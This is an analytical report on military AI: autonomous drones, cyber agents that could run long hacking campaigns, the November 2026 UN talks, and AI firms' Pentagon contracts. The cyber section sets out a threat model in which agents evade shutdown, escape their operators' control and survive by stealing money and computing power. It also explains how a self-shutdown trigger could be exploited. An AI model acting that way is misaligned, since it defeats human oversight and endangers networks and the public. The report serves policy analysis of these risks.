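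Capable agents may also spread. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless governments prohibit them. People currently do most of the adapting. Ukraine, for example, can keep its drones useful because its engineers retrain the software whenever Russia changes something. A poorer state or a criminal gang has few such engineers, so an agent that adapts by itself would be worth more to them than to a rich army. Criminals can also accept failure rates and civilian casualties that a lawful army could not.

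### Cyber agents that run their own campaigns

Agents that work on networks can spread more easily than drones because copying software costs almost nothing. In 2026, security researchers examined what would happen if agents could run entire hacking campaigns against well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. They considered agents at least about as capable as ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million.

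Such an agent would have to break into networks and stay there unnoticed. It would also have to keep itself running, which means finding and paying for computers to run on, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown. It would differ from ordinary malicious software mainly in its ability to adapt. Defenders can block a fixed program once they recognise it, but an agent could change its methods during an attack.

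The researchers' evidence varies widely in quality. The best is the 2025 espionage campaign, but people directed Claude's work there, so it does not show that an agent can work alone for months.

The forecast of 2028 to 2030 is weaker. The researchers call it a reasonable guess and their method naive. The method extends earlier trends in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months for software and every eight for hacking. By May 2026, AISI put the doubling time for software tasks at a little over four months. If a campaign required tasks 32 times as long as today's agents can manage, the five doublings would take 40 months at the eight-month rate and about 20 at AISI's rate. Neither estimate accounts for active defenders, because the tests behind these trends mostly don't include any.

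In the most speculative scenario, agents escape their operators' control and survive by stealing money and computing power. The researchers say this could start if an agent pursues the wrong goal, an enemy takes it over, or several agents interact in ways nobody predicted. They think early versions are unlikely to escape this way, because an agent would have to support itself, stick to its own objectives, and resist others' attempts to tamper with it or shut it down.

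Hacking tools can do damage beyond their targets without escaping in this sense. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, also infected computers in several other countries. It couldn't choose new targets, but an agent that transfers well could use whatever it found. If such an agent reached computers connected to a nuclear command system, a government might have very little time to decide whether someone was preparing a nuclear attack. The researchers call this possibility uncertain but potentially catastrophic.

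They recommend built-in shutdown mechanisms and approval by senior officials for high-risk operations. Shutdown mechanisms are difficult for the same reason as supervision under jamming. An agent that stays hidden by avoiding contact with its operators may not receive an order to stop. It could instead shut itself down when it detects something wrong, but defenders who learned what triggers the shutdown could then stop the agent at will, which might be an advantage for everyone except its operators.

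### The case that these risks are manageable

Shared flaws, spoofed sensors and stolen software all existed before AI. The Atlantic Council therefore concludes that the vulnerabilities military AI creates are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks. Attackers can steal a model, tamper with its training data, deceive its sensors or damage the computers it runs on, but armed forces already know how to defend data, sensors and computers. People remain the weakest part of the system, because they can be tricked and they lose skills they no longer practise.

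The Atlantic Council finds that escalation depends more on what an attack destroys than on whether AI carried it out. Using AI does not by itself make nuclear war more or less likely. In its most reassuring scenario, good security habits and a dependable power supply keep the risks manageable. The Council recommends backup communications that units have practised using, so that commanders still receive information if one link fails.

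These conclusions come from interviews, scenarios and a workshop, so they are informed judgements rather than measurements. They also don't rule out higher stakes. The Atlantic Council itself says that interference has greater consequences when armies depend on AI to see, decide and act, and that AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. Even a familiar fault can do far more damage when thousands of machines share it. Goal misgeneralisation is also hard to compare with cyber risks, because it needs no attacker.

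A stronger reply to the worries about transfer is that armies will use these systems anyway, and fragile ones are worse. If an agent mistakes buses for tanks in snow, better transfer saves lives. A drone that keeps following its chosen target under jamming is less likely to come down in a village than one that gets lost. The human decisions these systems would replace are rarely perfect either, since tired and frightened soldiers also attack the wrong people.

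Agents that could cope with any network would also help defenders, most of all organisations such as hospitals and water companies, which can seldom afford staff to watch their networks all night. But the security researchers who worry about autonomous attackers also point out that hospitals and utilities have struggled to adopt even today's best practices. A well-funded criminal group may therefore use new agents years before a rural hospital does.

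The reply is most convincing for narrow jobs with a clear goal, such as steering towards a target that a person has chosen, because better transfer then removes errors while delegating little to the agent. It is least convincing when the agent also decides what to attack, because each of the dangers above then applies to a decision that nobody may be able to correct.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

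Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, but the convention has no rules specific to them. According to Prompt Media, a group of government experts agreed on 4 September 2026 on elements that could form the basis of such rules, but did not decide whether the rules should be legally binding.

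That question dominated the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can stop an agreement. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia actively obstructed tighter limits and dragged out the talks. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, was among those that supported new rules or were willing to accept them.

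Early on 21 November the conference agreed to spend two years drawing up an international instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that, according to the conference's president, Julien Thöni, states will decide at the end whether the text is binding, non-binding or a mixture. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the conference's decision a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

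The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the lack of consensus on negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. In ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), the ICRC also says that AI systems showed in 2026 that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. The break-ins during that summer's cyber tests support this claim, though they involved software, not weapons.

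The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. The effect on adaptable agents depends on whether "unpredictable" refers to a weapon's actions or to their effects. An agent that transfers well to new environments may take routes its operators have never seen and still reach the intended result every time, while a fragile agent may behave predictably in every test and then do something absurd in an unfamiliar place. Rules that require predictable actions would therefore favour the fragile agent, but rules that require predictable effects would oblige someone to show what those effects will be in conditions nobody has tested.

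The usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers only systems that select their own targets, which excludes much of what armies use now. A drone that only follows a truck its pilot has picked would probably fall outside the definition, even if it finishes the attack with no radio link. States could ban the weapons the ICRC worries about most without grounding most of Ukraine's guided drones. But a software update could let one of these drones select its own targets, and inspectors would not see the difference from outside.

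### What AI developers have promised

While the diplomats talked, the companies that build the most capable models negotiated their own limits with the Pentagon. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". But he also wrote that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable. He added that they need proper oversight and guardrails, which do not exist today.

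The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Shah reports that the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, so the two sides disagreed less about present plans than about who sets the limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September.

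On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that openly enforcing restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers. An August ruling against a parallel designation remained in effect, so the legal position was unsettled.

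Anthropic and the Pentagon meant different things by "reliable". Anthropic worried that a model might do the wrong thing in an unfamiliar situation, while the Pentagon worried that it might refuse instructions. An agent could therefore fully meet one side's standard and fail the other's. Better transfer would help with Anthropic's concern, but it would not prevent refusals that the company had built in on purpose.

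OpenAI accepted an agreement with the Department of War and says it has the same red line against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons (*Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). The contract it quotes is narrower and forbids the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so this clause alone doesn't ban the system from directing them.

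OpenAI relies more on a technical barrier. Its models run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and staff involved, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This argument is fairly persuasive for drones at the front, where jamming would make a weapon that needs a constant link to a data centre useless. It is less persuasive for a model that assigns targets to a large group of drones before they take off. The barrier could also weaken as engineers fit more capable models onto small computers, unless OpenAI keeps refusing to supply such models.

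Google's limits are looser. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that, under the contract, the system "is not intended for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it agreed to adjust its safety filters on request. One lawyer told the outlet's source that the wording has no legal force. Another noted that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person intervenes between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

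xAI also has a contract for classified work. In February a US official said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to drop their ordinary users' guardrails for Pentagon work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). OpenAI's own account, published two weeks later, says that it does not provide models with the guardrails off. Outsiders can't check either statement, because the work is classified.

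Company promises therefore vary with each contract, and a government that dislikes one company's terms can choose another. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, so it does not fill this gap. Anthropic's limit is also partly temporary, because it rests in part on the technology being unreliable. If future models handle unfamiliar situations well, the company could still demand oversight and guardrails, but it could no longer argue that the weapons are unreliable.
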